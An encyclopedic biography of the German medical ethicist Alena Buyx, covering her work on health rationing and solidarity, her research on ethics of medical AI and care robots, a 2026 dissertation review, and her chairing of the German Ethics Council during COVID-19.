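# Alena Buyx: medical ethicist and former chair of the German Ethics Council

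## Training and early career, 1997 to 2018

Alena Buyx (born 1977) is a German physician and medical ethicist who has held the chair of Ethics in Medicine and Health Technologies at the Technical University of Munich since 2018. She was a member of the German Ethics Council, the country's independent advisory body on ethical questions, from 2016 to 2024, and chaired it from 2020, through most of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the eleven years before she joined the Council, much of her work concerned what the members of a health system owe one another.

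### Studies and first posts

From 1997 to 2004 Buyx studied medicine alongside philosophy and sociology at the universities of Münster and York and at University College London (UCL), according to the German Ethics Council's profile of her. In 2005 she received the *Approbation*, the state licence to practise as a physician; the *Magister Artium*, the degree that German humanities faculties awarded before they adopted the master's; and the *Dr. med.*, a research doctorate that German medical students often complete during their studies. Physicians need the doctorate to use the title "Doktor", but not to practise. Her doctoral dissertation was in neuroscience and did not concern ethics.

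In 2006 she became an assistant professor at Münster's Institute for Ethics, History and Philosophy of Medicine. She had already begun to publish on how a health system with limited funds should ration care. In 2005 she published an article in German on personal responsibility as a criterion for distributing care, and in 2006 she edited a volume on rationing with her colleagues Schöne-Seifert and Ach. According to Forum Alpbach's *Alena Buyx*, she received early-career prizes from the German Academy for Ethics in Medicine in 2005 and the European Association for Philosophy of Medicine and Health Care in 2007.

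She spent 2008 to 2009 as a visiting scholar in Harvard Medical School's programme in ethics and health. Her paper "Personal responsibility for health – why we don't like it and why maybe we should" appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2008. It concerns the proposal that a publicly funded health system might consider patients' own conduct when setting priorities, so that someone who drank heavily for thirty years could wait longer for a new liver than someone who did not. The objections are that illness has many causes, habits are rarely a free choice, and doctors who allocate treatment by merit end up judging their patients. But members of a common insurance scheme pay for one another, and it is not obviously unreasonable for them to expect some care with the common fund. The "maybe" in the title suggests that Buyx supported the idea only tentatively. She returned to the liver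 example in 2015 as first author of an article on alcohol abstinence before transplants in the physicians' journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*.

In 2011, Buyx published a paper in the *British Medical Journal* with Friedrich and Schöne-Seifert on rationing health care by thresholds of minimum effectiveness. Under such a threshold, the health system does not pay for a treatment if its expected benefit is too small, for example a drug that adds a few days of life on average. The test applies to the treatment, so nobody has to ask how the patient fell ill. It also differs from the more familiar test of cost-effectiveness, which a treatment with a tiny benefit can pass if it is cheap enough. However, somebody must decide where to set the threshold, and an average can hide a minority of patients who would gain a great deal.

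From 2009 to 2012 Buyx worked in London as Assistant Director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that reports on ethical issues in biology and medicine and advises policy makers. In 2011 she and a co-author, Tait, published a paper in *Science* on an ethical framework for biofuels. In 2012 she and two colleagues explained to German readers the Council's recommendations on the genetic tests and whole-body scans that companies sell directly to consumers.

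### Solidarity

In 2011 the social scientist Barbara Prainsack held a six-month fellowship at the Nuffield Council and worked with Buyx on what "solidarity" means in bioethics. Their report, *Solidarity* (2011), was Buyx's largest piece of work from her London years. The Council commissioned it, but according to a disclaimer at the front, its views are those of the two authors alone.

Prainsack and Buyx found that writers used the term "solidarity" inconsistently. Some used it to describe the fact that members of a group hang together, while others used it to call for more cohesion, occasionally in place of an argument. In the 1990s both sides in the dispute over genetic information and insurance had appealed to solidarity, an example that Prainsack and Buyx take from the philosopher Jørgen Husted. One critic, Rippe, had dismissed the concept as "theoretically unfruitful and even misleading".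 They also noticed that societies with strong welfare institutions seem to talk about solidarity very little until somebody threatens those institutions.

They answered the charge of vagueness by defining solidarity, at its most basic, as "shared practices reflecting a collective commitment to carry 'costs'" to help others. The costs may be financial, social or emotional, and can be of any size, so lending a phone to a stranded fellow passenger counts, as does donating an organ. Sympathy does not count until somebody acts on it. The helper may well benefit too, but need not.

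Prainsack and Buyx distinguish solidarity from charity, reciprocity and responsibility. In their account, people act in solidarity when they recognise a likeness between themselves and the person they help. The two need to be equal only in the respect that matters, so a healthy woman might help her ill neighbour because she could fall ill herself. Charity goes from the better-off to the worse-off, who have no claim to it. Reciprocity depends on getting something back, which solidarity often brings but does not require. Responsibility, Buyx's earlier subject, carries a threat of consequences for people who fail in it, while solidarity usually carries no such threat unless law or social stigma adds one.

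Prainsack and Buyx arrange these practices in three tiers, according to how firmly institutions have fixed them:

- **Between individuals (tier 1).** Two air travellers realise that they will both miss the same connection, and one helps the other. The missed flight is the relevant similarity. If both also have diabetes, that is beside the point here, though in a clinic it might be the whole point.
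- **Within groups (tier 2).** Helping becomes the expected conduct among people who share a situation. Patients with the same disease form a self-help group, pass on information and raise money for research.
- **In law and contract (tier 3).** The expectation hardens into enforceable rules, as in welfare states, private contracts and international treaties.

Prainsack and Buyx include law in their account of solidarity, so a compulsory contribution to a welfare system can be an act of solidarity. Some theorists disagree, holding that help is no longer solidarity once the recipient has a right to it. Prainsack and Buyx also claim that solidarity in law always grows out of informal practice, even if the practice later declines while the law remains. They add that some observers think this has happened to the welfare state. They do not treat solidarity as good by definition, since people can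 also attack outsiders out of solidarity with their own group.

The report applies the idea to three cases: research biobanks, the swine flu pandemic (including vaccination, triage and restrictions on movement) and diseases linked to lifestyle. The lifestyle case led back to personal responsibility. Both sides invoke solidarity when they argue over whether people with risky habits should pay higher premiums, and one side reasons that people who live unhealthily have already let the other members down. In *Solidarity* (2011), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' web page introducing the report, Prainsack objects that most such diseases have several causes, some of them social, which makes it very hard to trace one person's illness to that person's behaviour. This practical objection is strong for most patients, but it does not settle what a system should do in the rare case where the cause is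 plain, and there the question in the title of Buyx's 2008 paper still applies.

### A research group, the Habilitation and Kiel

In 2012 Buyx began leading her own research group at Münster, "Bioethics and Political Philosophy", funded by the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether programme for early-career researchers. She ran it until 2014 while also working as a senior research fellow at UCL's School of Public Policy, a post she held until 2015. Her publications from this period include work on justice in global health, the emigration of medical staff from poor countries and antibiotic resistance.

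In 2013 she completed her Habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification that traditionally opens the way to a professorship. It gave her the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a subject independently, in the ethics, history and theory of medicine. The University of Münster records the title of the work as *Begriffe der politischen Philosophie und ihre Anwendung in Debatten der biomedizinischen Ethik* ("Concepts of political philosophy and their application in debates of biomedical ethics"). The title is a fair description of her work since 2005, because rationing and solidarity concern the relation between citizens and institutions much more than what a single doctor should do at a bedside.

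In 2014 the University of Kiel appointed Buyx Professor of Biomedical Ethics and head of a department in its Institute of Experimental Medicine. She won a teaching award there in 2015. From 2013 to 2016 she sat on the Central Ethics Committee of the German Medical Association. She joined the German Ethics Council in 2016 and moved from Kiel to Munich in 2018.

### The book, and solidarity in a biobank

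Prainsack and Buyx continued to develop their account of solidarity. *Solidarity in Contemporary Bioethics* (2012), a journal article, presented it to academic readers. They published a paper on the governance of biobanks in 2013 and a German book, *Das Solidaritätsprinzip*, in 2016. Their English book, *Solidarity in Biomedicine and Beyond*, is dated 2017. The legal scholar Edward Dove goes through it chapter by chapter in *Book review* (2017).

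The definition of solidarity had changed slightly, to "enacted commitments to accept costs" to help people in whom one recognises a relevant similarity. In 2011, the similarity had appeared in the description of the lowest tier rather than in the definition.

Prainsack and Buyx apply their idea most fully to health databases and biobanks. A biobank stores tissue samples and data from many donors for research, often for studies nobody has thought of when the donor signs. The usual safeguard is consent, so consent forms grow longer. Prainsack and Buyx think this approach sets the donor's interest against the common interest and then tries to maximise both. They would start from a donor willing to accept some burden to benefit others, and ask what the biobank owes that donor in return.

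In their view, the database should serve the public interest and not only profit, and it should publish a mission statement so that people know what they are joining. Those who run it should treat donors as equal partners, stay open to public scrutiny, and make both general results and findings about individuals available with as few barriers as possible. Donors should not take part merely because they expect a payment or another personal reward.

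The more unusual proposal is a "harm mitigation fund" for donors. Conventional governance concentrates on managing risk in advance, but Prainsack and Buyx accept that some risk always remains and want more attention to harm after it occurs. The owner or funder of a database would pay a fixed sum each year, or a fixed share of total funding, into the fund. It could help a donor who was harmed by a data leak but could not win damages in court because nobody had broken a rule. It could also help where legal compensation was too small. This would give donors more practical protection than further warnings about risk. How well it would work depends on how much money goes in and who judges the claims.

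Organ donation provides an example of each tier: a living donor who gives to a stranger, a club of registered donors whose members get priority for organs, and a law that presumes consent unless a person opts out. Prainsack and Buyx object to British regulators calling living donations to strangers "altruistic". They argue that altruism means acting purely for others, while real donors have mixed motives, and that the label may put off people who would give out of fellow feeling. Buyx had already written about incentives for donation after death in 2009.

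Prainsack and Buyx also return to lifestyle in the book, where they accept "nudges", small prompts towards healthier choices, if they address the whole population and do not stigmatise particular groups. A health system can then encourage healthy behaviour without dividing its members into deserving and undeserving.

Dove admires the book but questions one point. Prainsack and Buyx had softened their historical claim of 2011, now writing that solidarity in law has "typically – but not always" followed informal solidarity among individuals and groups. Yet a footnote still describes individual practices that involve choice as "a vital precondition for solidaristic laws and regulations". Dove asks whether they would have to call a law illegitimate if it did not grow out of such practices, because it would not reflect the customs of the society it governs.

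The tension between the two statements matters because governments sometimes create a common insurance scheme among people who had no habit of paying for one another. Part of an answer is that Prainsack and Buyx had denied in 2011 that solidarity is good by definition, so a law without solidaristic roots need not be a bad law; it can rest on justice or on a parliamentary majority. But it lacks support from existing social practices. In their last chapter they write that whoever wants to preserve institutional solidarity must "foster social practices that emphasise similarity", so Dove's problem concerns whether such a law will last more than whether it is legitimate. This still does not explain how a vital precondition can have exceptions.

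### The dissertation and its review in 2026

In her 133-page medical dissertation of 2005, Buyx studied how the brain divides the work of attention between its two hemispheres in healthy left-handers and right-handers. She used functional transcranial Doppler sonography, in which ultrasound probes on the head measure how fast blood flows through the arteries that feed each hemisphere. Blood flows faster to the hemisphere that is working harder, so researchers can compare the two while a volunteer performs a task to see which is doing more of it.

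In February 2026 Stefan Weber, a communication scholar whom German media often call a "plagiarism hunter", accused Buyx of academic misconduct in her medical dissertation. His report, Plagiatsgutachten's *73 Text- und Quellenplagiatsfragmente*, lists 73 passages and references that he says she took without proper acknowledgement, mostly from five older dissertations in the same faculty. He relies largely on shared mistakes, such as the same misspelt name or wrong page number, to infer that she copied references without consulting the originals. Weber concedes that nearly all the passages reproduce existing knowledge and that the literature review matters far less in a medical dissertation than the experiment, but he regards two overlaps in the discussion chapter as aggravating. Buyx rejected the accusation, hired lawyers and promised to cooperate with the university, according to Particle.news'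 *Buyx Denies Plagiarism Allegations as Münster Begins Preliminary Review of 2005 Thesis*. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Ex-Ethikrat-Chefin Buyx darf Doktortitel behalten*, the medical faculty appointed a commission, which found shortcomings but no grounds for revoking the doctorate, and the faculty council followed its recommendation on 1 December 2026. Buyx told the Funke newspaper group that the university had cleared her "in all essential points" and had confirmed the core of her independent scientific work.

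## The Munich chair and research on AI in medicine, from 2018

Buyx holds a chair at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and directs its Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine. According to TUM, she works on classic dilemmas in clinical practice, on biotechnology and medical research, and on justice in health systems. Solidarity is still one of her five listed research topics.

Buyx's publications on AI grew out of work on data. In 2018 she published a commentary on collecting patients' data to build computer-based assistance systems for clinics. The same year she, Amelia Fiske and Barbara Prainsack asked whether the age of big data needed a new profession, the "health information counselor". The first paper on her institute's list with "artificial intelligence" in its title dates from May 2019 and is about psychotherapy.

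### Robot therapists

In *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now*, Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx (2019) asked what ethical issues arise when software takes over work that trained therapists used to do. Fiske worked at Buyx's institute, and Peter Henningsen worked in psychosomatic medicine at TUM's hospital. They searched the literature and judged what they found by established principles of medical ethics, discussing first the benefits, then general concerns, and then problems in particular applications.

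Their subject was "embodied" AI, meaning systems that respond to patients through a robot or an on-screen character without an expert steering them. This excludes video sessions with a human therapist and software that reads scans. The paper's examples include Woebot and Tess, chatbots for depression and anxiety. Patients with psychosis talked to computer-generated faces that represented the voices they heard. Paro, a furry robot seal, kept people with dementia company, while the robots Kaspar and Nao practised social skills with autistic children. The paper also discusses sex robots, which some researchers had proposed as a treatment for sexual dysfunction and paedophilia.

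Fiske and colleagues thought the greatest benefit was access. A chatbot can reach people who live far from any therapist, have no insurance or feel too ashamed to ask for help. Some patients may also prefer a machine. In one study the paper cites, patients leaving hospital overwhelmingly preferred a virtual agent to a person because they could control how quickly they received information.

The most serious risk concerns the same people. A therapist whose patient threatens suicide has a duty to alert others, but it was unclear how a chatbot that someone uses alone at home would do this. Fiske and colleagues ask what should happen if a chatbot detects a risk of self-harm in an area with no service to refer the person to, which is often where chatbots add the most.

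Other worries are about the relationship between patient and machine. People comply more readily with a robot's requests than with a person's, which could help patients change habits but also make manipulation easier. Patients may transfer feelings to the machine, as they do to therapists, but no person is there to receive them. An autistic child might get better at interacting with the robot but not with other children. A health system might also use cheap software as an excuse to employ fewer therapists.

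The paper ends with seven recommendations. Regulators should decide which of these systems need formal assessment and approval, and professional associations should write guidelines, including on how to train young doctors. Health systems should use the tools to add to existing care. Trained clinicians should ideally supervise them, and any app offered outside a clinic should have a demonstrably reliable way to recognise danger and refer the user. The other three recommendations are transparency and proper consent, scrutiny of the algorithms for bias, and research into long-term effects on patients and their relationships. Despite the many concerns it raises, the paper describes the technology as "promising" and calls for more randomised trials.

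The paper describes the technology as it was in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when few of these systems had gone through large trials. Some trial evidence now exists. A 2026 scoping review, *Embodied Intelligence Applications in Health Care Populations*, describes a three-arm trial by Karhiy and colleagues in which an embodied system reduced perceived stress about as much as human therapists did. Its users also kept to the programme better than participants with a human therapist or a plain chatbot. This goes against one of the doubts raised in the 2019 paper, in which Fiske and colleagues cited research where patients kept to online treatment less well without a human therapist. But perceived stress is much easier to treat than psychosis or suicidal depression, and the trial result does not address the problem of referral.

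Buyx and colleagues wrote about the subject again in 2021, in a German article on psychotherapy with an autonomous AI, with Eva Kuhn as first author. Buyx also addressed it in a 2023 commentary on conversational AI, written with Michael Holohan and Fiske.

### Embedded ethics

Fiske and colleagues had noted that developers often designed such systems without thinking explicitly about ethics. Assessing finished products can do little about that. *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020), a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, proposed a remedy. Eight people wrote it, with Stuart McLennan as first author and Buyx as last, and they included the roboticist Sami Haddadin and the science and technology scholar Ruth Müller. Two years later, five of them and a new co-author, Daniel Tigard, set out the method in more detail, again with McLennan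 first and Buyx last.

The second paper, *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022), starts from the view that there are already more than enough ethical principles for AI. One review had counted 84 documents with ethical guidelines. Most developers have no training in turning a principle like justice into a design decision, and ethics committees usually see a medical device only when it reaches clinical trials, when much of the design is already fixed. The group therefore wants ethicists on the development team from the planning stage.

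They think it is best to have one or more ethicists as full members of the team. If there is no money for that, an outside ethicist can regularly join the development meetings. They reject the option of consulting an ethicist only when the developers think they have a problem, because the developers may not have noticed the most important problems. The ethicist may come from philosophy or a social science, but must understand the basics of machine learning or robot design, and of the relevant branch of medicine.

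Before work starts, the team agrees how often it will meet, who makes the decisions and how it will handle disagreements. In meetings the ethicist asks who will benefit from the device, whom it could harm and whether the training data leave anyone out. When an issue arises, the ethicist looks for comparable cases in the literature and offers the team more than one defensible option. The ethicist also states which ethical theory the analysis relies on and why it suits the project. The lead developer can keep the final decision, or the team can share it more widely. A lead developer who keeps it is in much the same position as a doctor, who remains responsible after consulting a hospital ethicist. Ideally the team then publishes an account of the issues, including those it failed to resolve.

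Little of this was new. Ethicists and social scientists had worked alongside the Human Genome Project, and McLennan and colleagues point to Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who had spent years attending laboratory meetings and co-authoring papers at Harvard's Wyss Institute. But they distance themselves from "responsible research and innovation", an older approach that focuses more on policy and that some of its proponents link to making products acceptable and marketable. They argue that an embedded ethicist should not assume that technology is the best answer to a social need.

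In a 2020 TUM interview, *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*, Buyx gave the example of engineers in Garmisch-Partenkirchen who were planning model flats in which older people would live with robots. An open layout with few doors would let the robots move around freely. At a joint meeting, somebody noted that residents used to private rooms might find this upsetting, which the engineers had not explicitly considered. Buyx did not say whether they changed the layout, but the example shows why an ethicist has to be involved early, since a layout is much easier to change before it is built.

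### GARMI, a care robot

The flats belonged to a larger TUM programme on robots for old age, whose main product is GARMI, a humanoid robot intended for emergency help, telemedicine and rehabilitation. The programme became the pilot for embedded ethics. Buyx, Haddadin, Müller and the legal scholar Iris Eisenberger led the project, "Responsible Robotics". *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz et al., 2024) describes more than four years of the project. Svenja Breuer is the first of eleven authors, including Buyx and several roboticists.

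The embedded researchers joined in 2020, two years after the robotics programme began, so they missed the formative stage, which they consider crucial to their method. The engineers were building their first prototype at the time. The embedded researchers held their own weekly meetings, attended the engineers' planning meetings, presented their work there and interviewed the engineers. Two roboticists, funded by the embedded team's grant, joined that team and acted as go-betweens.

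Their first finding was that the engineers said they wanted feedback from nurses, but in practice showed them videos, assured them that there was nothing to fear and had them operate a robot arm. Breuer and colleagues objected that these sessions served mainly to win acceptance, so the engineers had little chance to learn what nurses know about care. In response, they held a workshop in which three roboticists and three nursing experts built Lego models of a future care robot and discussed the values behind them.

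Later the whole team ran focus groups with health workers and members of the public, using scenarios from the laboratory's current research. The public sessions were only partly successful, because participants kept turning from the mundane scenarios to superintelligence and robots that replace nurses altogether, which gave the engineers little they could use. The sessions with health professionals were more useful.

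The clearest change to the robot was the addition of a recorder. The ethicists had been working on the philosophical concept of responsibility, but the lawyers raised the more immediate questions of who would have to answer for an injury caused by GARMI and how anyone would find out what had happened. An investigator would need stored data, so the engineers proposed a recorder. The focus groups added that nurses and older users, as well as technical experts, should be able to understand the recording, so the team included a tool that shows the incident visually.

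A recorder in a frail person's home is also a surveillance device, and Fiske and colleagues had raised concerns about this kind of monitoring in 2019. In TUM's *Robotics in nursing care*, team member Maximilian Braun says that the recorder stores "all interactions with the robot" and that the system then displays them in virtual and anonymised form. The project's funder, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), lists the project's four principles for robots in elderly care in *RESPONSIBLE ROBOTICS (RR-AI)*: "data minimization", data security, transparency and visualisation. The team proposed encryption and digital signatures to keep outsiders from reading or altering the recordings, but these measures do not settle how much the robot should record. The paper that presented the recorder lists ten authors. Buyx, who helped to lead the project, is not among them.

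### Methods and newer papers

By 2024 the group had used the approach in seven projects. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche et al., 2024) presents nine methods drawn from them. Theresa Willem is the first of the paper's fifteen authors and Buyx the last. By then the group spoke of "embedded ethics and social science", and most of the methods come from social research.

At the planning stage, the embedded researcher reviews the literature and maps everyone with a stake in the project. During development, the researcher observes the laboratory, interviews the team as well as patients and other outsiders, runs focus groups, checks for bias and holds workshops to share the results with the developers. At the end, the ethicists and engineers publish together so that the findings also reach technical readers. Willem and colleagues advise against using the empirical methods without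 proper training.

Felix Meissen and seven co-authors, including Buyx, studied bias in AI models that learn what a normal chest X-ray looks like and flag anything unusual. The models worked unequally well for men and women, and the gap was wider among old patients, which left old women at a particular disadvantage. Checking for sex and age separately would have missed this combined effect.

Another kind of check looks for information missing from a dataset. In a project called METHAD, a team built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. Lukas Meier, Alice Hein, Klaus Diepold and Buyx published a proof of concept in 2022. An algorithm given only the number of extra months a treatment might bring would give bad advice, so the team let users also enter the patient's expected quality of life afterwards. In a project on brain implants, observing researchers and patients revealed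 a gap in what happens after a clinical trial ends, and the group concluded that such trials need exit plans.

Several papers from 2025 continue the work on data. Fiske, McLennan, Buyx and five others weighed the benefits and risks of collecting data on patients' race and ethnicity for medical AI. Willem led two more, co-written with Buyx, one on the categories in public datasets and one on bias in models of single-cell data.

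TUM also lists a paper in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, "A Framework Aged Well: Principlism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence". Principlism is the approach of the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who ask doctors to weigh four duties: to do good, to avoid harm, to respect the patient's autonomy and to be just. *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice* explains that the four count equally and that each holds unless another outweighs it.

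The title's favourable verdict has some support. *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a 2025 review of 227 articles, found that every ethical consideration they raised fitted under at least one of the four principles. But this may only mean that the principles are very broad. That would fit an old objection by the philosophers Clouser and Gert, taken up again in *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025), that the principles are "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters", and so give no guidance when two of them conflict.

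Embedded ethics falls between the two positions. McLennan and colleagues accepted in 2022 that the four principles could serve as a starting point for medical AI, because medicine has shared aims and a professional history that the technology industry lacks. They doubted that the principles would apply neatly to new technology, and expected ethicists and developers to work out together what each one requires in a given project. In the GARMI project, "avoid harm" came to require a recorder that a nurse can read.

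### Independence, cover and evidence

An ethicist who works beside the engineers for four years may find it harder to criticise them. Breuer and colleagues review earlier projects in which embedded social scientists felt marginalised or ended up serving their host laboratory. Some avoided raising problems openly for fear of damaging their own research. If the lead developer makes the final decision, the ethicist can also be overruled. McLennan and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper.

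The embedded team in the GARMI project owed its independence partly to its funding. It did not depend on the robotics programme for money, because bidt paid each participating chair separately. The team did criticise its hosts over the sessions with nurses. The funding arrangement is hard to copy in a company, where an ethicist paid by the firm would depend on it financially. McLennan and colleagues leave open who would pay an ethicist in industry, but suggest that firms might, because scandals are expensive.

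Embedded ethics can also become "ethics washing", in which a developer hires ethicists mainly to look responsible. When TUM's interviewer raised this in 2020, Buyx replied that nobody could be certain of avoiding it. She said that embedded ethics alone would not make AI ethical, and that this would ultimately take laws, codes of conduct and possibly state incentives. McLennan and colleagues likewise thought that regulation or certification would sometimes be necessary. They also proposed a public account of disagreements and unresolved issues. This is a good safeguard, but it has to respect trade secrets, which a company could use as a reason to leave out the most embarrassing parts. None of the seven Munich projects was a company's own product team, so the method has not yet been tested in the hardest setting.

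There is little evidence that embedded ethics changes products. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that the literature on such collaborations contains little about clear effects. In their own case, they cite the recorder and roboticists who became more open to nurses' concerns, and they call the evidence that training in another discipline changes what researchers pay attention to "tentative". They also took part in the project they describe. Engineers worried about liability might have built a recorder without an ethicist. The requirement that nurses and older users should understand it is better evidence, because it came from the focus groups.

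Defenders can answer that the method aims to prevent harm, and that prevented harm cannot be counted. That is true, but one could defend almost any precaution this way. A comparison between similar projects with and without an embedded ethicist would be more helpful, and the Munich group's accounts do not include one. Such evidence matters in practice because the method is expensive. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post throughout a project, and concede that many teams, especially in poorer countries, cannot afford it.

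## Member and chair of the German Ethics Council, 2016 to 2024

Buyx joined the German Ethics Council in 2016. During the pandemic, the council had to advise on rationing, personal responsibility and solidarity, the subjects of her early work. But its texts are the work of some two dozen people, and how far a reader can take them as her opinion depends largely on the council's rules of procedure.

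### How the Council works

The Council's legal basis is the Ethics Council Act, in force since 1 August 2007. It provides for 26 members from fields such as medicine, the sciences, theology, philosophy and law, and requires them to represent a variety of ethical approaches. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, proposes half the members and the federal government the other half. The President of the Bundestag then appoints them for four years, and can reappoint them once. Members may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government.

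According to its published rules, the German Ethics Council usually chooses its own topics, though the government or the Bundestag can request one. A working group drafts a text, which the full Council discusses and adopts. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the members present, while a separate procedure applies to Opinions, the Council's full reports. Members who disagree can attach a dissenting statement. When an Opinion contains one, the Council prints members' names under the position they chose and leaves out those who abstained. The text goes to the Bundestag and the government, and neither has to follow it.

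The members elect their chair by secret ballot. The chair runs the meetings, prepares the agenda, represents the Council in public and, with the vice-chairs, examines members' conflicts of interest. The chair cannot tell members how to vote, because the rules bind them only to their conscience. The chair also doesn't fully control the agenda, since the Council settles it by resolution at the start of each meeting, and any seven members can force an extra meeting. A chair therefore has more influence over how the public hears of a recommendation than over what it contains. When Buyx presented a Council text to the press, she spoke for the majority, whether or not she had voted with it.

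### Election as chair

According to TUM, Buyx worked during her first term on Council texts about health data, the coronavirus crisis and intervention in the human germline, meaning genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. In 2019, the World Health Organization named her to an expert committee on global standards for governing human genome editing, and she served on it until 2021.

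In April 2020 she began a second term on the federal government's proposal. The Bundestag rejected both candidates of the far-right party AfD (German Ethics Council, *President of German parliament Wolfgang Schäuble appoints members*, 2020), and the Council started work with 24 members. It elected Buyx as chair at its first meeting, on 28 May 2020, according to its press release of the same day (German Ethics Council, 2020). The vice-chairs were the lawyer Volker Lipp, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the neuroscientist Susanne Schreiber. Buyx's English profile on the Council's website wrongly dates her chairmanship from April 2019. The theologian Peter Dabrock was chair until his term ended in April 2020.

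The new Council's first task was a request from the health minister, Jens Spahn, for advice on certificates of immunity.

### Who should get the vaccine first

In September 2020 Spahn also asked for advice on who should get the first vaccines, which would be scarce. Members of the Ethics Council, the Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO) and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, formed a joint working group and published their advice on 9 November. At that point no developer had published results from a final-stage vaccine trial.

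*How should access to a COVID-19 vaccine be regulated?* (2020), by STIKO, the German Ethics Council and the Leopoldina, argues that a doctor's ordinary duty to do the best for each patient must take second place in a severe shortage, because the aim is then enough protection for as many people as possible. Justice requires equal treatment for people at equal risk and priority for those at greater risk. People at lower risk show solidarity by temporarily giving up their claim. The paper combines these considerations in a test of urgency, based on how likely a person is to die, need intensive care or infect somebody vulnerable.

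This produced three groups. People at high risk because of age or illness came first, especially those in care homes. Health and care workers in close contact with patients came second, and people in key public functions, such as police officers and teachers, came third. The working group wanted state vaccination centres to give the injections and parliament to put the order of priority into law. Insurance status was to play no part.

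Although the group accepted that age alone does not prove that a particular person is in danger, it sorted people by category because checking each case would have taken too long in a fast-moving epidemic. This was reasonable, but categories work only if the people in them get appointments. In its 2022 review, the Council reported complaints that people in assisted living had waited longer than others with the same priority, and similar complaints about homeless people and refugees in shared housing.

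The paper also held that vaccination requires informed, voluntary consent, and that "undifferentiated, general compulsory vaccination can therefore be ruled out". At most, the state might require vaccination for a clearly defined group, such as staff in constant contact with high-risk patients, and only after long enough experience with the vaccine. Buyx (2020) presented the same position nine days later in *How should access to a COVID-19 vaccine be regulated?*, her slides on the paper.

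### Compulsory vaccination

A year later Germany had plenty of vaccine, but about 30 per cent of the population was not fully vaccinated and hospitals in many places were at their limits. On 2 December 2021 the federal government and the heads of the state governments asked the Council to assess a general vaccine mandate. It replied 20 days later with an ad hoc recommendation, the short form it uses for urgent questions.

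The German Ethics Council's *Ethical Orientation on the Issue of General Mandatory Vaccination* (2021) bases much of its reasoning on the proportionality test of German constitutional law. A mandate must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, be necessary because no milder means would work as well, and not impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. Protecting unvaccinated people from themselves is not a legitimate aim, because adults may refuse even treatment that would plainly help them. Raising the vaccination rate for its own sake is probably not legitimate either. Protecting other people, including patients whose operations hospitals had cancelled, could be.

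The Council considered vaccination a moral duty, but it thought a legal duty justified only if the country could not otherwise manage a severe crisis. It added that a mandate would come too late for the wave then under way. It also refused to put all the blame on the unvaccinated, pointing to poor organisation and communication in the vaccination campaign.

Twenty members voted for the recommendation and four against. The 20 agreed that a mandate should go beyond the staff of health and care institutions, whom a new law already covered, but they disagreed about how far:

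| Position | Members | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for adults at particular risk, such as older people | 7 | They are the likeliest to need intensive care, so this is the mildest way to protect hospitals |
| Mandate for all adults who can be vaccinated | 13 | Only very high coverage can contain the virus lastingly and spare the young further restrictions |
| Against the recommendation | 4 | None given separately |

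The Council ruled out vaccination by physical force and asked for personal invitations, advice and a national vaccination register. It did not state which members held which position, so Buyx's vote cannot be determined from the text.

The seven and the 13 disagreed partly about the goal. If the state only wants to keep intensive care units working, it can concentrate on the people most likely to need them, and more than three million people over 60 still lacked full vaccination. The 13 wanted to contain the virus, and vaccination can only do that to the extent that it prevents infection. The Council knew that protection against infection faded and that the new Omicron variant might weaken it further. In its 2022 review it wrote that the vaccines protected less well against infection with later variants but still protected well against severe illness. That finding favours the narrower mandate,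 although the 13 had other arguments, including long COVID and the difficulty of defining risk groups fairly.

The text also differs somewhat from its chair's academic work. The Council defined solidarity as a willingness to set aside one's own claims, which is an attitude rather than a practice. One argument it listed against a mandate was that nobody could then choose vaccination out of solidarity. That objection carries less weight on Prainsack and Buyx's account, which includes law as a tier of solidarity.

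In April 2022 the Bundestag voted down compulsory vaccination for the general population, including a version limited to older people.

### The 2022 review

That same month the Council published a full Opinion on the pandemic, *Vulnerability and Resilience in a Crisis*. Its working group, led by the ethicists Sigrid Graumann and Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, asked how a society should weigh freedom against health protection when the measures it takes also do harm.

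The German Ethics Council's *Vulnerabilität und Resilienz in der Krise* (2022), the short German version, describes that harm. Early in the pandemic, care homes banned visitors and kept residents inside. The states relaxed these rules in May 2020 after public criticism, but studies found that residents' mental abilities and emotional state had declined. Children, adolescents and students suffered markedly more anxiety and depression than before. Hospitals treated and operated on far fewer patients in 2020 than in 2019, and the Council expected the full damage to become visible only over the following years.

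The Council's main conceptual point was that everybody is vulnerable, but to different things. A healthy 15-year-old is at little risk from the virus but could be harmed a good deal by a year without school or friends. Politicians who consider only the risk of infection will overlook this. The state may still single out some groups for special protection, but it also has to take into account the burdens this places on everybody else.

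The German Ethics Council's press release on the Opinion, *Lessons learned* (2022), lists recommendations including better communication, compensation for special burdens and a say for people who usually have little influence on decisions about them. At the press conference, Graumann (2022) stressed that nobody in communal housing should face avoidable health risks through collective quarantine, in which all residents are confined together after an outbreak. Buyx (2022) added in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Vulnerabilität und Resilienz in der Krise“* that the state has a duty to collect the data needed to judge whether restrictions are proportionate, and that Germany still lacked this data two years into the pandemic.

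### The government's advisory board

Buyx also sat on the federal government's COVID-19 advisory board from December 2021 to April 2023. In the month of the mandate recommendation, she was advising the government on that board while chairing the independent Ethics Council, which the government had asked for an assessment.

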